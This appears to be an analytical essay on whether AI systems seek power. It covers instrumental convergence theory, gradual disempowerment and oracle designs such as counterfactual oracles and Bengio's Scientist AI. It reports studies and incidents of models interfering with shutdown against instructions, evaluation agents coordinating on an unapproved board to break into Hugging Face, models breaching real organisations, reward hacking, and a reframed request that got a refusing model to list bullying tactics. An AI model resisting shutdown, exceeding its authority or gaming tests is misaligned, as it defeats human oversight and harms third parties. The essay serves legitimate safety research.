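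*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its population badly risks strikes, lost revenue or an army that won't obey. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on human cooperation, and people will lose much of the leverage they get from being needed.

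They argue that losses in one area then cause losses in others. For example, a company that makes money with few employees can spend some of it lobbying for laws that suit such companies. People could see this happening and still find it hard to stop, because any company or country that held back would fall behind. Humans might eventually lose influence over their own future permanently. This could happen without any AI exceeding its permissions or planning a takeover, because people grant the authority themselves, each time for reasons that look good at the time.

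Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system faithful to its user doesn't determine who ends up with influence. They are responding to the objection that people could use AI to defend their interests. For example, a citizen could have an assistant read every proposed law and organise opposition to the bad ones. But an AI that serves a company perfectly will help the company against the citizen, and the company can afford more AI.

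In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that authority will spread so far. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, and think businesses will keep control because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be profitable. They also expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. Their argument seems plausible when a company loses money from its own system's errors, but less convincing when the errors mainly hurt other people, such as those who received Robodebt letters.

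Sienicki and Sienicki accept that gradual disempowerment is possible but object to inferring it from delegation alone. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if no realistic way to reverse it remains, and that needs separate evidence. Nobody has produced such evidence, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence before the loss became permanent.

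Robodebt offers evidence for both sides. People reversed it through lawsuits, legal advice and eventually a public inquiry, which is how Sienicki and Sienicki would expect a healthy society to recover. But even though the whole formula fitted on one line and journalists had exposed its errors within months, the government took almost three more years to stop using it.

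## Would a goal-directed system seek power that nobody gave it?

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials gave a formula its power, and the formula did nothing to get more. A system with a goal might try to get more, because power would usually help it reach the goal. If so, withholding authority would protect people only where the system also lacked the access to act without permission.

### Means that suit almost any end

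In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need to fear death to do this, because it can't win games while switched off and more computing power would help it find better moves. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

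The idea's usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal, and the thesis is that very different final goals lead to many of the same instrumental ones. Bostrom listed five: staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For example, suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. However many computers it has, one more would let it calculate more digits, but people might want that computer for something else.

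Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of the goals on Bostrom's list are forms of power. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on even without the survival instinct that Zador and LeCun said machines lack.

One item on the list, goal preservation, is disputed even as a matter of logic. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips lets somebody change its goal to making staples. It will stop making paperclips, but by then it will no longer have that goal, so it never neglects a goal it has at the time. The difficulty with this argument is that the machine still has the paperclip goal when it decides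 whether to allow the change, and it can foresee the result.

### One state or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

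Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to one final state, in which the agent is permanently shut off. Going right lets it choose among three other final states. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four states independently from the same distribution, say a random number between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right three times in four. With 99 states on the right, it would be there 99 times in 100.

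Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, they measure it by the best reward the agent can still reach, averaged over the possible goals. An agent that goes left gets one random number, which averages 0.5, while an agent that goes right gets the largest of three random numbers, which averages 0.75. So going right gives the agent more power, and it is also the best move for most goals. But the paper also includes an environment where gaining power is not the best move for most goals.

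The theorem doesn't require rewards to be random. Suppose we know that the agent values the off state at 4 and the others at 3, 2 and 1, so it goes left. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four states, and in 18 of them the 4 is on the right, so the agent goes right. In general, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one, which is what "most" means in the theorem.

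The result assumes that the number of states is finite, that the agent observes which state it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger, and the agent must have no other way to reach either set. The version that covers final states also assumes that the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, so rewards it gets on the way to a final state don't count.

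Shutdown fits these conditions well because nothing comes after it. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions don't resemble the game's score, but most still favour avoiding the ghosts at the start, because a dead player can't reach any of the thousands of other final states. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop us from deactivating them, "if physically possible". An agent without access to its off switch may have the same incentive but no way to act on it.

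They only conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and wrote that they did not yet understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Real systems learn their policies through training, and those policies are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory to learned policies, but he has since argued that trained systems don't generally aim at the reward used to train them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as a loss.

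### Which goals are likely?

The figure of three in four depended on giving every state the same chance of being the best, but companies don't choose an AI's goals at random. Suppose training reliably makes the off state worth 0.9 to the agent, while the other three rewards are still random. The best of those three exceeds 0.9 only about 27% of the time, so the agent will now usually go left, even though we have changed only our assumption about its goals and not the number of options.

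Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection using himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he places on those two outcomes, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing never made all those rearrangements equally likely. He argues that an intelligent system that learns from reasonably good data could, in the same way, reliably come to prefer shutdown to harming humanity.

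Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. Tarsney defends the use of a random goal as a way to represent ignorance. If most goals favour seeking power, designers who aren't sure what goal they've instilled shouldn't be extremely confident that they've trained the tendency out. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often training fails. The reward hacking described earlier shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, though cheating on a programming test is far from disempowering humanity.

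Thorstad also questions the practice of counting states. In the example with one state on the left and three on the right, suppose we replace the off state with 100 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep in different ways and from which it can never return. If we draw rewards at random again, the best state is one of these 100 about 97% of the time. By the reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, we could then make most AI systems safe by telling them about these states.

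One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states. Thorstad agrees, but then the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number. A version of the argument that doesn't count states is less vulnerable to this objection. If an agent's goal concerns something outside itself, such as coffee or carbon dioxide, shutting down leaves the result to somebody else, which usually gives the agent some reason to stay on. People give machines goals of this kind.

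Even if a goal-directed system has an incentive to seek power, that incentive may be too weak to matter. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the theorem comes closest to supporting the first.

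To show that language models also weigh more than one consideration, Thorstad gave GPT-4o one of Russell's thought experiments. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But like o3's answers about its cheating, this response is weak evidence of what a model will do during a task.

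In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw favors no outcome over any other, and we can't infer how much Sia likes one outcome from how much it likes another. Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, even if one of them would bring it money or keep it running.

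He does find that Sia tends to choose acts whose results are more certain, to keep its desires, and, in decisions with several stages, to choose acts that leave it more choices later. The last of these biases agrees with the example of one state or three. But having more choices is not the same as having more resources. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the milk.

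Gallow's results are only partly reassuring. If Sia had to choose between continuing its work and disempowering humanity, random desires would favour disempowering humanity half the time. He shows that if Sia had four acts to choose from, the chance of its choosing any particular one would be at least 12.5%. He argues against Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but grants that the biases he finds may give some reason to worry. Because his results describe an agent with random desires, we can't use them to estimate how likely a trained system would be to make such a choice.

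Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this often doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. Suppose one path lets an agent choose between apples and bananas, and another offers only apples. The first gives more power whatever the agent likes. But if the second path offers cherries or dates, we can't tell which gives more power without knowing what the agent likes. The prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would include almost every option it could have had otherwise. So the theory is most useful for predicting what very capable systems with very large opportunities will do, and much less useful for a chatbot or an office assistant.

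### Is the danger in the plan?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, argued that the danger of advanced AI lies in effective plans for very difficult goals, whoever carries them out. He called it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about agents or self-awareness. On his view, an adviser that can't act could still be dangerous if people carried out its plans, even though it has no off switch to guard and no resources to take.

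Bensinger asks us to imagine picking a plan at random, with some allowance for length, from every plan that anyone could write down. We know only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He believes that executing the plan at the press of a button would very probably kill everyone. A plan that succeeds at something so hard usually involves gaining knowledge and abilities that could do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes possible threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat. On this view, instrumental convergence is a property of plans, so a system that only writes them down is not much safer than one that also acts on them.

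Yudkowsky had defended a similar view in a 2021 written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. Ngo described an AI that takes a hypothetical situation and reports the best plan for reaching some goal in it. He said this AI reasons about consequences but, unlike a system that picks its words to further its own goals, doesn't choose what to say in order to bring anything about.

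Yudkowsky thought that Ngo's planner might be slightly safer, but that people would greatly overestimate the difference. If somebody enters the present state of the world as the hypothetical situation, the planner produces a plan for the real world, and carrying it out might take only one more line of code. He held that a strong enough search for effective plans is dangerous in itself. In his older thought experiment, a device with no mind keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. A man asks the device to get his mother far away from the burning building where she is trapped, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body across the street.

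Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different harms. Ngo's planner has no reason to deceive its readers, which removes one important risk. But if the goal they gave it leaves out something they care about, it can still give them a plan that would kill people.

In 2026 Alexander Turner, who had led the work on the theorem, rejected the claim that the danger lies in the plans themselves. He pointed out that Bensinger's argument concerns what most successful plans have in common, whereas instrumental convergence concerns what most goals have in common. To say that a system will probably produce a dangerous plan, we have to assume something about how it generates and selects plans, such as that it picks them at random with an allowance for length. A system with an aversion to lying would end up with different plans from one that hates people, even if both could choose from the same set.

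Suppose a million plans would reach some goal, and 990,000 of them are deadly. A system that picks one at random will choose a deadly plan 99% of the time. Now suppose training makes the system a thousand times less likely to produce any given deadly plan than any given safe one. The deadly plans together then carry the same weight as 990 safe ones, against the 10,000 safe plans, and the risk falls to about 9%. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on how the system generates plans.

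How much success a system gives up by avoiding dangerous plans still depends on the world. If only a few safe plans exist, or if they work less often than dangerous ones, a system that refuses to consider dangerous plans will fail more often. Turner argues that whether a system accepts this higher failure rate depends on the system itself. He allows that a weaker claim may be true: training a system hard for success will by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

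One reply to Turner is that counting possibilities often gives a good first prediction. If somebody closes a sliding door between two equal tanks of gas, we can be sure that neither side will hold more than 55% of the gas, because hardly any arrangement of the molecules is that uneven. A door could trap more gas on one side by opening and closing at precisely the right times, but nobody expects an ordinary door to do that. Perhaps most training methods have as little control over a system's plans as an ordinary door has over the molecules.

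The evidence from present systems doesn't favour that comparison, since language models asked about the climate give conventional answers, very unlike a random selection. Bensinger would reply that nobody has yet asked a model for a superhuman plan and received one that works. He also doubts that learning from human text would keep a much more capable system humanlike, because a program can predict people or clouds without resembling either. He could be right, but this is a prediction about future systems, and the argument from counting plans doesn't establish it.

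### Reading the plan first

An AI that only gives advice needs people to carry out its plans, and they can read each plan before acting on it. How much this helps depends on what share of its plans are dangerous, which is unknown.

Reviewers' approval is much weaker assurance that a plan is safe when most of the proposed plans are dangerous. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of dangerous plans and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. If the system proposes 1,000 plans of which 10 are dangerous, they will approve about 891 safe plans and, on average, half a dangerous one, so an approved plan has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being dangerous. If 990 of the 1,000 are dangerous, the same reviewers will approve about 50 dangerous plans and 9 safe ones, so about 85% of the approved plans will be dangerous.

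The 95% is also generous for plans whose harm isn't obvious. In Russell's story about ocean acidification, the delegates would have to notice that the proposed reaction uses up oxygen. Chemists could work that out if they thought to check, but the plan might give them no reason to. A plan that only a superhuman system could devise may contain many such steps.

Some steps would be easier to notice. An effective climate plan might recommend connecting the AI adviser directly to the electricity grid because human operators react too slowly. Instrumental convergence could appear this way in a system that only gives advice. The plan works better if the system has more power, so the system recommends that people grant it. A reader can reject that step, but the recommendation may also be sensible, as companies' reasons for giving software more authority often are.

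The reviewers' error rate can also rise if the system learns from their decisions, because training may replace faults they notice with ones they miss, as with the simulated booking assistant.

Reviewers could avoid most hidden dangers by rejecting every plan they don't fully understand. But they would also reject many of the plans that made a superhuman adviser worth consulting. People under pressure, such as a government facing a famine, might not be willing to give those up.

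### Systems that resisted shutdown

Researchers can now test some of these arguments, which were once entirely theoretical. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2026 on more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. They gave each model a simple task and let it run commands on a computer. Partway through, the model received notice that the computer would shut down before the task was finished.

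Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish their task. In some versions, even when researchers explicitly told them not to interfere, some models did so up to 97% of the time. Others rarely or never resisted. Clearer and firmer instructions affected how often models interfered, but models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

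This was an artificial test, so nothing was harmed. The result fits the coffee story, because the models interfered when they had a task to complete. But the behaviour could also have a simpler cause. Companies train models to get past obstacles such as faulty code and error messages, and a model might treat an impending shutdown as one more obstacle. Either way, the result doesn't show that the models value their own survival.

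The models had no permission to prevent the shutdown, but they had the means, because the researchers had let them run commands on the machine that was about to turn off. A chatbot without such tools could only have asked people to leave it on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that the attackers were probably a large group of its own agents, which had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability.

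After a brief independent investigation, METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

That motive makes the incident look like a much larger version of o3's reward hacking, with another company's systems as the target. Omohundro had predicted that even a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines. The incident is poor evidence for the stronger claim that such systems will try to disempower humanity, because the agents don't seem to have wanted lasting control over anyone and hundreds of them took no part. But it does show that agents can break into a company to find out about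 a test.

Nobody had authorised the agents to attack Hugging Face. However, a test of hacking ability has to give agents some means of hacking, and OpenAI was relying on isolation to keep them within the test. The agents started with the tools they already had and went on to exceed their authority. Thierry's condition, that humans must decide to hand over executive control, is only half met, because people did decide to let the agents act, but for a much narrower purpose.

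Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during security evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The evaluations had been set up incorrectly, so these models could also reach further than anyone had intended.

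Simulations let researchers measure how often this happens without putting a real company at risk. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

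In this comparison, the more capable model went outside its task more than four times as often as the other, although many people expect more capable systems to stay within their limits because they understand better what people want. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The version of Astra that OpenAI released also refuses advanced hacking requests, so these rates don't describe what ordinary users will see.

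## Can a system be built that only answers and wants nothing?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had hacking tools and a task that hacking seemed to help with. One way to prevent such incidents is to build AI that only answers questions, with no tools and no task to pursue. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for something like this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He objected that its researchers neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool, while worrying about superintelligent agents.

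*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints a passage in which Karnofsky uses Google Maps as his example. It was far better than he was at planning routes, but it wasn't trying to maximise anything. It displays a route, which the driver can take or ignore.

*Tools versus agents* quotes his general definition. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool explains the calculation to its user, including the action's probable intermediate effects and other actions that would score well. Asked to prevent human suffering, such a tool might list two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who read the list would choose the second.

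Karnofsky's tool searches for the highest-scoring action, which makes it goal-directed and therefore not a tool in Bostrom's sense. Yudkowsky, replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, called it a "planning Oracle", which fits better. Google Maps can safely minimise a single number because every option it considers is a route along existing roads, just as Nordhaus's climate model could adjust only saving and emissions. A planner for ending suffering has no such limit on its options. Its plans would also have far more consequences than anyone could read, so the summary has to leave most of them out. If it leaves out the one the user would have objected to, the user will approve the plan.

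### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who uses a pseudonym, argued that AIs limited to pure computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for the pressure on people who build and buy these systems to choose agents.

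An agent is more efficient than a system that only answers, because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. It should also become more intelligent, though the reason is less obvious. Solving a hard problem takes many small decisions, such as which source to consult, which experiment to run and when to give up on an approach. A system that makes those decisions and learns from the results should get better at them than one that leaves them to its user.

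Language models only partly support this claim. They acquire most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no actions. But companies now add reinforcement learning and software tools because this makes the models more useful.

A tool may also advise its user to turn it into an agent, as in the climate plan that recommended connecting the adviser to the electricity grid. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its user's resources, probably the cleverest, so the best plan may be to let it run the project.

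### Forecasts that change what they predict

A system that only made predictions would not recommend itself for anything, but it could still change what happens, because people act on predictions. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called a prediction performative when making it influences the predicted outcome. For example, when an app forecasts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and add traffic to it.

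Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors but has lent out most of their money and can repay only 300 of them this week. Every Monday, an oracle that everybody trusts announces whether there will be a run on the bank. If it announces a run, 800 people ask for their money, the bank runs out of cash after repaying 300, and the forecast is correct. If it announces that there won't be a run, only the usual 100 or so ask, the bank pays them, and that forecast is correct too.

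Accuracy can even favour the run. Let the oracle announce a probability, and score it by its squared error:

error = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a run and 0 for no run

Suppose also that in calm weeks there is a 5% chance that other bad news starts a run. If the oracle announces 5%, people stay calm, and its average squared error is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475. If it announces 100%, a run is certain and its error is zero.

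Perdomo and colleagues would call both forecasts performatively stable, which means that once people have reacted to the forecast, no other number would have fitted the results better. But only the forecast of 100% is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest error when we count its own effects. An oracle that aimed for the best possible score would therefore ruin the bank, even without any ill will towards the depositors, because panics are easier to predict than calm weeks.

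This incentive exists only if the oracle's announcements can affect its score. A model trained to predict old newspapers can't improve its score by starting a panic, because the newspapers have already come out.

### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design meant to remove the incentive while still answering questions about the future.

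At the bank, the oracle might produce its forecast each Monday, and a random number generator would then pick about one week in 20. In those weeks, a machine would seal the forecast before anyone could read it and later score it against what happened. In all the other weeks, people would read and use the forecast, and the oracle would get the same fixed score whatever it predicted.

Only the sealed weeks now count toward the score, and nobody reacts to a sealed forecast. In those weeks, a forecast of 100% would have an average error of 0.95, and a forecast of 5% would have an average error of 0.0475. The oracle has to answer before the draw, so its best policy is to forecast 5% every week, including the weeks when people see the forecast.

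One of the design's drawbacks is that each answer describes a world in which nobody read it. This is fine for a warning. If the oracle gives a 60% probability and the government responds by guaranteeing the deposits, the forecast has served its purpose by helping to prevent the predicted outcome. But the government can't use the oracle to learn what will happen after the forecast comes out.

Somebody also has to discard one forecast in 20, and it may be the one that would have saved the bank. Sealing fewer forecasts would waste less but leave the system less to learn from. Even at one in 20, weekly forecasts for a single bank would take about 38 years to yield 100 scored answers, although forecasting for many banks would speed this up. The sealed weeks also have to resemble the others, but if depositors are used to hearing a forecast on Monday morning, silence might frighten them.

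A more basic limit is that somebody must be able to check the answer later. We could score a forecast of next year's emissions, but we couldn't score a forecast for 2100 until then, and a machine may never be able to check an answer about which climate policy is best.

The oracle must also aim only for this week's score. If it aimed for later scores too, it could use the forecasts people read to make the world more predictable, and so score higher in a later sealed week.

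Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design restricts how much the oracle can say. People write a short list of possible answers, and the oracle picks one. A choice among 16 drugs carries only four bits of information, which is enough to name the most promising drug but not to talk anyone into anything. But because people write the list, the oracle can't offer a plan that nobody had considered.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

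Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made a more ambitious proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and estimate probabilities without acting in it. They intended it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help develop more capable AI safely. They also worried that its forecasts, especially of elections, could change the outcome, so they suggested having it predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

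*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the formal version of Scientist AI, starting with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, and may pick up human aims as it does so. Scientist AI would instead learn from records of who said what. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data would record only that the society wrote this in 2025. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs would go in as facts. The system would therefore learn to explain why someone wrote "I would do anything to avoid being switched off", rather than to imitate it.

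Whenever somebody has claimed something, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true. It does this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and its maker would announce success for 90% of drugs that work and 50% of drugs that don't. After the announcement, the chance that the drug works is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 31%

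A system that had recorded the announcement as a fact would put the chance at 100%.

The central rule is that the training data stay fixed and nothing that happens as a result of the system's answers may reward or penalise it. This rules out training on users' approval, the incentive that made Oberman's adviser build reliance. It also rules out the much more innocent-looking practice of trying several versions of the predictor on real questions and keeping the most accurate. In the bank example, that test would select the version that predicts a run. Later records of an answer's effects may be added to the data for a future system, but only as ordinary evidence. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor trained this way "disinterested", because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

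A separate program then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the prediction would raise the odds of a harm that people have specified, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the prediction from the user.

The same program would deal with performative forecasts. It would look for a number q such that

q = the probability of the event if the system announces q

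For the bank, 5% and 100% both satisfy this equation. Somebody could write a rule that makes the program choose 5%, the less harmful forecast. The choice would then depend on a line of code that anyone can inspect, when it could otherwise have depended on a hidden goal.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Training never produces a perfect predictor, and an imperfect one could make dangerous errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor is very unlikely to cause harms that require many errors to fit together.

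Their example is a mental health chatbot whose replies have to pass the predictor's harm check. Suppose the harm is serious damage to 100 people who were healthy when they started using the chatbot, and that damaging each person takes 100 harmful replies. For this harm to occur, the predictor would have to judge 10,000 harmful replies safe. Many predictors make some errors, but very few would make all 10,000. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one divided by a 1 followed by 20,000 zeros.

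Training could still find these rare predictors if something guided it towards them. A search for a needle in a haystack is much easier with a metal detector. But the training score never depends on what happens after release, so it provides no such guidance, and training could favour a dangerous predictor only by accident. The main theorem puts these points together:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

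R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training starts, in any group with about the same training score. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows from these definitions by simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but a search that found none would not show that R is small.

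The figure with 20,000 zeros should not be very reassuring either. The paper offers it only as a rough illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. They may not be, because a single gap in what a predictor has learned can cause many errors. If one predictor in 1,000 had failed to learn that constant flattery is bad for lonely people, it might approve most of the 10,000 replies for that one reason. R would then be closer to one in 1,000. Dangerous predictors may also not be rare if the errors involved hardly affect the training score, a related problem discussed in the paper's appendix.

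The argument also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the harm check. The check looks at one answer at a time, and small risks compound. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000, from one in a million to about 2%. The developers would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer. They would also have to decide what counts as harm, and make sure that nobody had chosen the training data to steer the system's predictions.

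### Misuse, honest error and added agents

Bengio and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm from their guarantee, including misuse and unintended error. An honest answer is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. A predictor with too little data about heavy snow could overestimate the chance that the conservatory owner's beam will hold.

They also exclude agents that people build on top of the predictor, which matters most for the climate example. A short program could use the predictor to rank possible actions and then carry out the top one, like the program that picked the lowest-emission plan from a chatbot's suggestions. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would be an agent with the objective that Thierry and Russell worried about. The harm check could block the worst actions, but whoever wrote the program could remove it.

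The 2026 paper reports no working system. It lists requirements for software that would turn ordinary text into records of who said what, but does not provide a complete algorithm. Its claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and it leaves open how much would be enough. One test it suggests is to train an existing language model further on data of this kind and see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. A good result would support the general approach but would be weaker evidence for the full design, which does not start from an existing language model.

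### Is answering a way of acting?

Critics of oracles object that a system which answers a series of questions is an agent whose actions are its answers. People act on one answer, then ask about a situation that the answer helped to create.

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), Mattsson, Berker and colleagues add that a highly capable AI might not stay an oracle. They ask why it would not act directly in the world or try to change how it is contained. They also cite Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier argument that isolating an AI offers little assurance if its aims conflict with those of its users.

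Bengio and colleagues would reply that their predictor, Scientist AI, would not choose its answers for their effects, just as a pocket calculator doesn't. Nothing in its training would reward it for steering people, and it would keep no memory between questions, which makes a long scheme harder. They say that, unlike earlier proposals to confine a finished superintelligence, their plan would isolate the system from the start of training, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

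I find this reply convincing as long as nothing selects predictors by their effects, but the training rule covers only the developer, and customers select predictors too. If several companies sold such predictors and people kept buying the one whose forecasts came true most often, the market would favour the predictor that announces bank runs. No rule about training would remove this pressure, though it would be far weaker than the pressure from training itself, because training adjusts a system millions of times while a market chooses among a handful of products.

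A system might also have information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this by having the system break difficult questions into explicit statements, give each one a probability, and use them to reach its final answer. A reader could then check the reasoning, and a false explanation would tend to make the probabilities inconsistent, which the training penalises. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may contain information that never appears in any statement.

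### Advice that helps both sides

Mattsson and colleagues' main result, published in October 2026, is about an AI that means well but can't tell who is asking. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, it refused. They then said they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and asked what strategies to expect. It gave them a list that would be equally useful to a bully.

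The researchers used a mathematical game to test whether a cleverer AI could find advice that helps only the victim. In the game, an attacker and a defender compete, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Both see the AI's advice, and the attacker is at least as good at calculation as the defender. The researchers proved that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it always lets the attacker work out his. This is because in nearly all such games, each side's best strategy can be calculated fairly easily from the other's. For example, if an AI publishes the best way to divide a guard's time between two doors, a burglar can use it to work out how often to try each one.

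In a simpler example, treasure lies in one of two places. Two rivals, an attacker and a defender, each search one place, and they split the treasure if they choose the same one. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she gets three quarters on average, because the attacker guesses wrong half the time. If it tells both, each gets half again.

The theorem concerns misuse, which Bengio and colleagues exclude. It doesn't show that a predictor will have hidden goals, so it leaves the argument for Scientist AI's honesty intact. Its standard of help is also demanding, since the advice must give the defender her best strategy in every game. Mattsson and colleagues show that an AI can sometimes help only the defender if it reveals just part of what it has learned. The AI could also ask questions that a genuine victim would find easier to answer,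 or the company could vet its users, as companies already do when they offer their most capable models to approved customers first.

Their results cast more doubt on the idea that an oracle can always safely stay silent. In one of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. With no AI present, he makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. An AI that can prove a defender is strong will do so, because that scares the attacker off. But when the AI says nothing, he infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5, even though the AI was trying to help.

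Scientist AI's harm check also relies on withholding answers. Bengio and colleagues say their analysis assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where it is itself risky need separate treatment. If a system usually answers chemistry questions but refuses one about a particular mixture, the person asking learns that the mixture is probably worth investigating.

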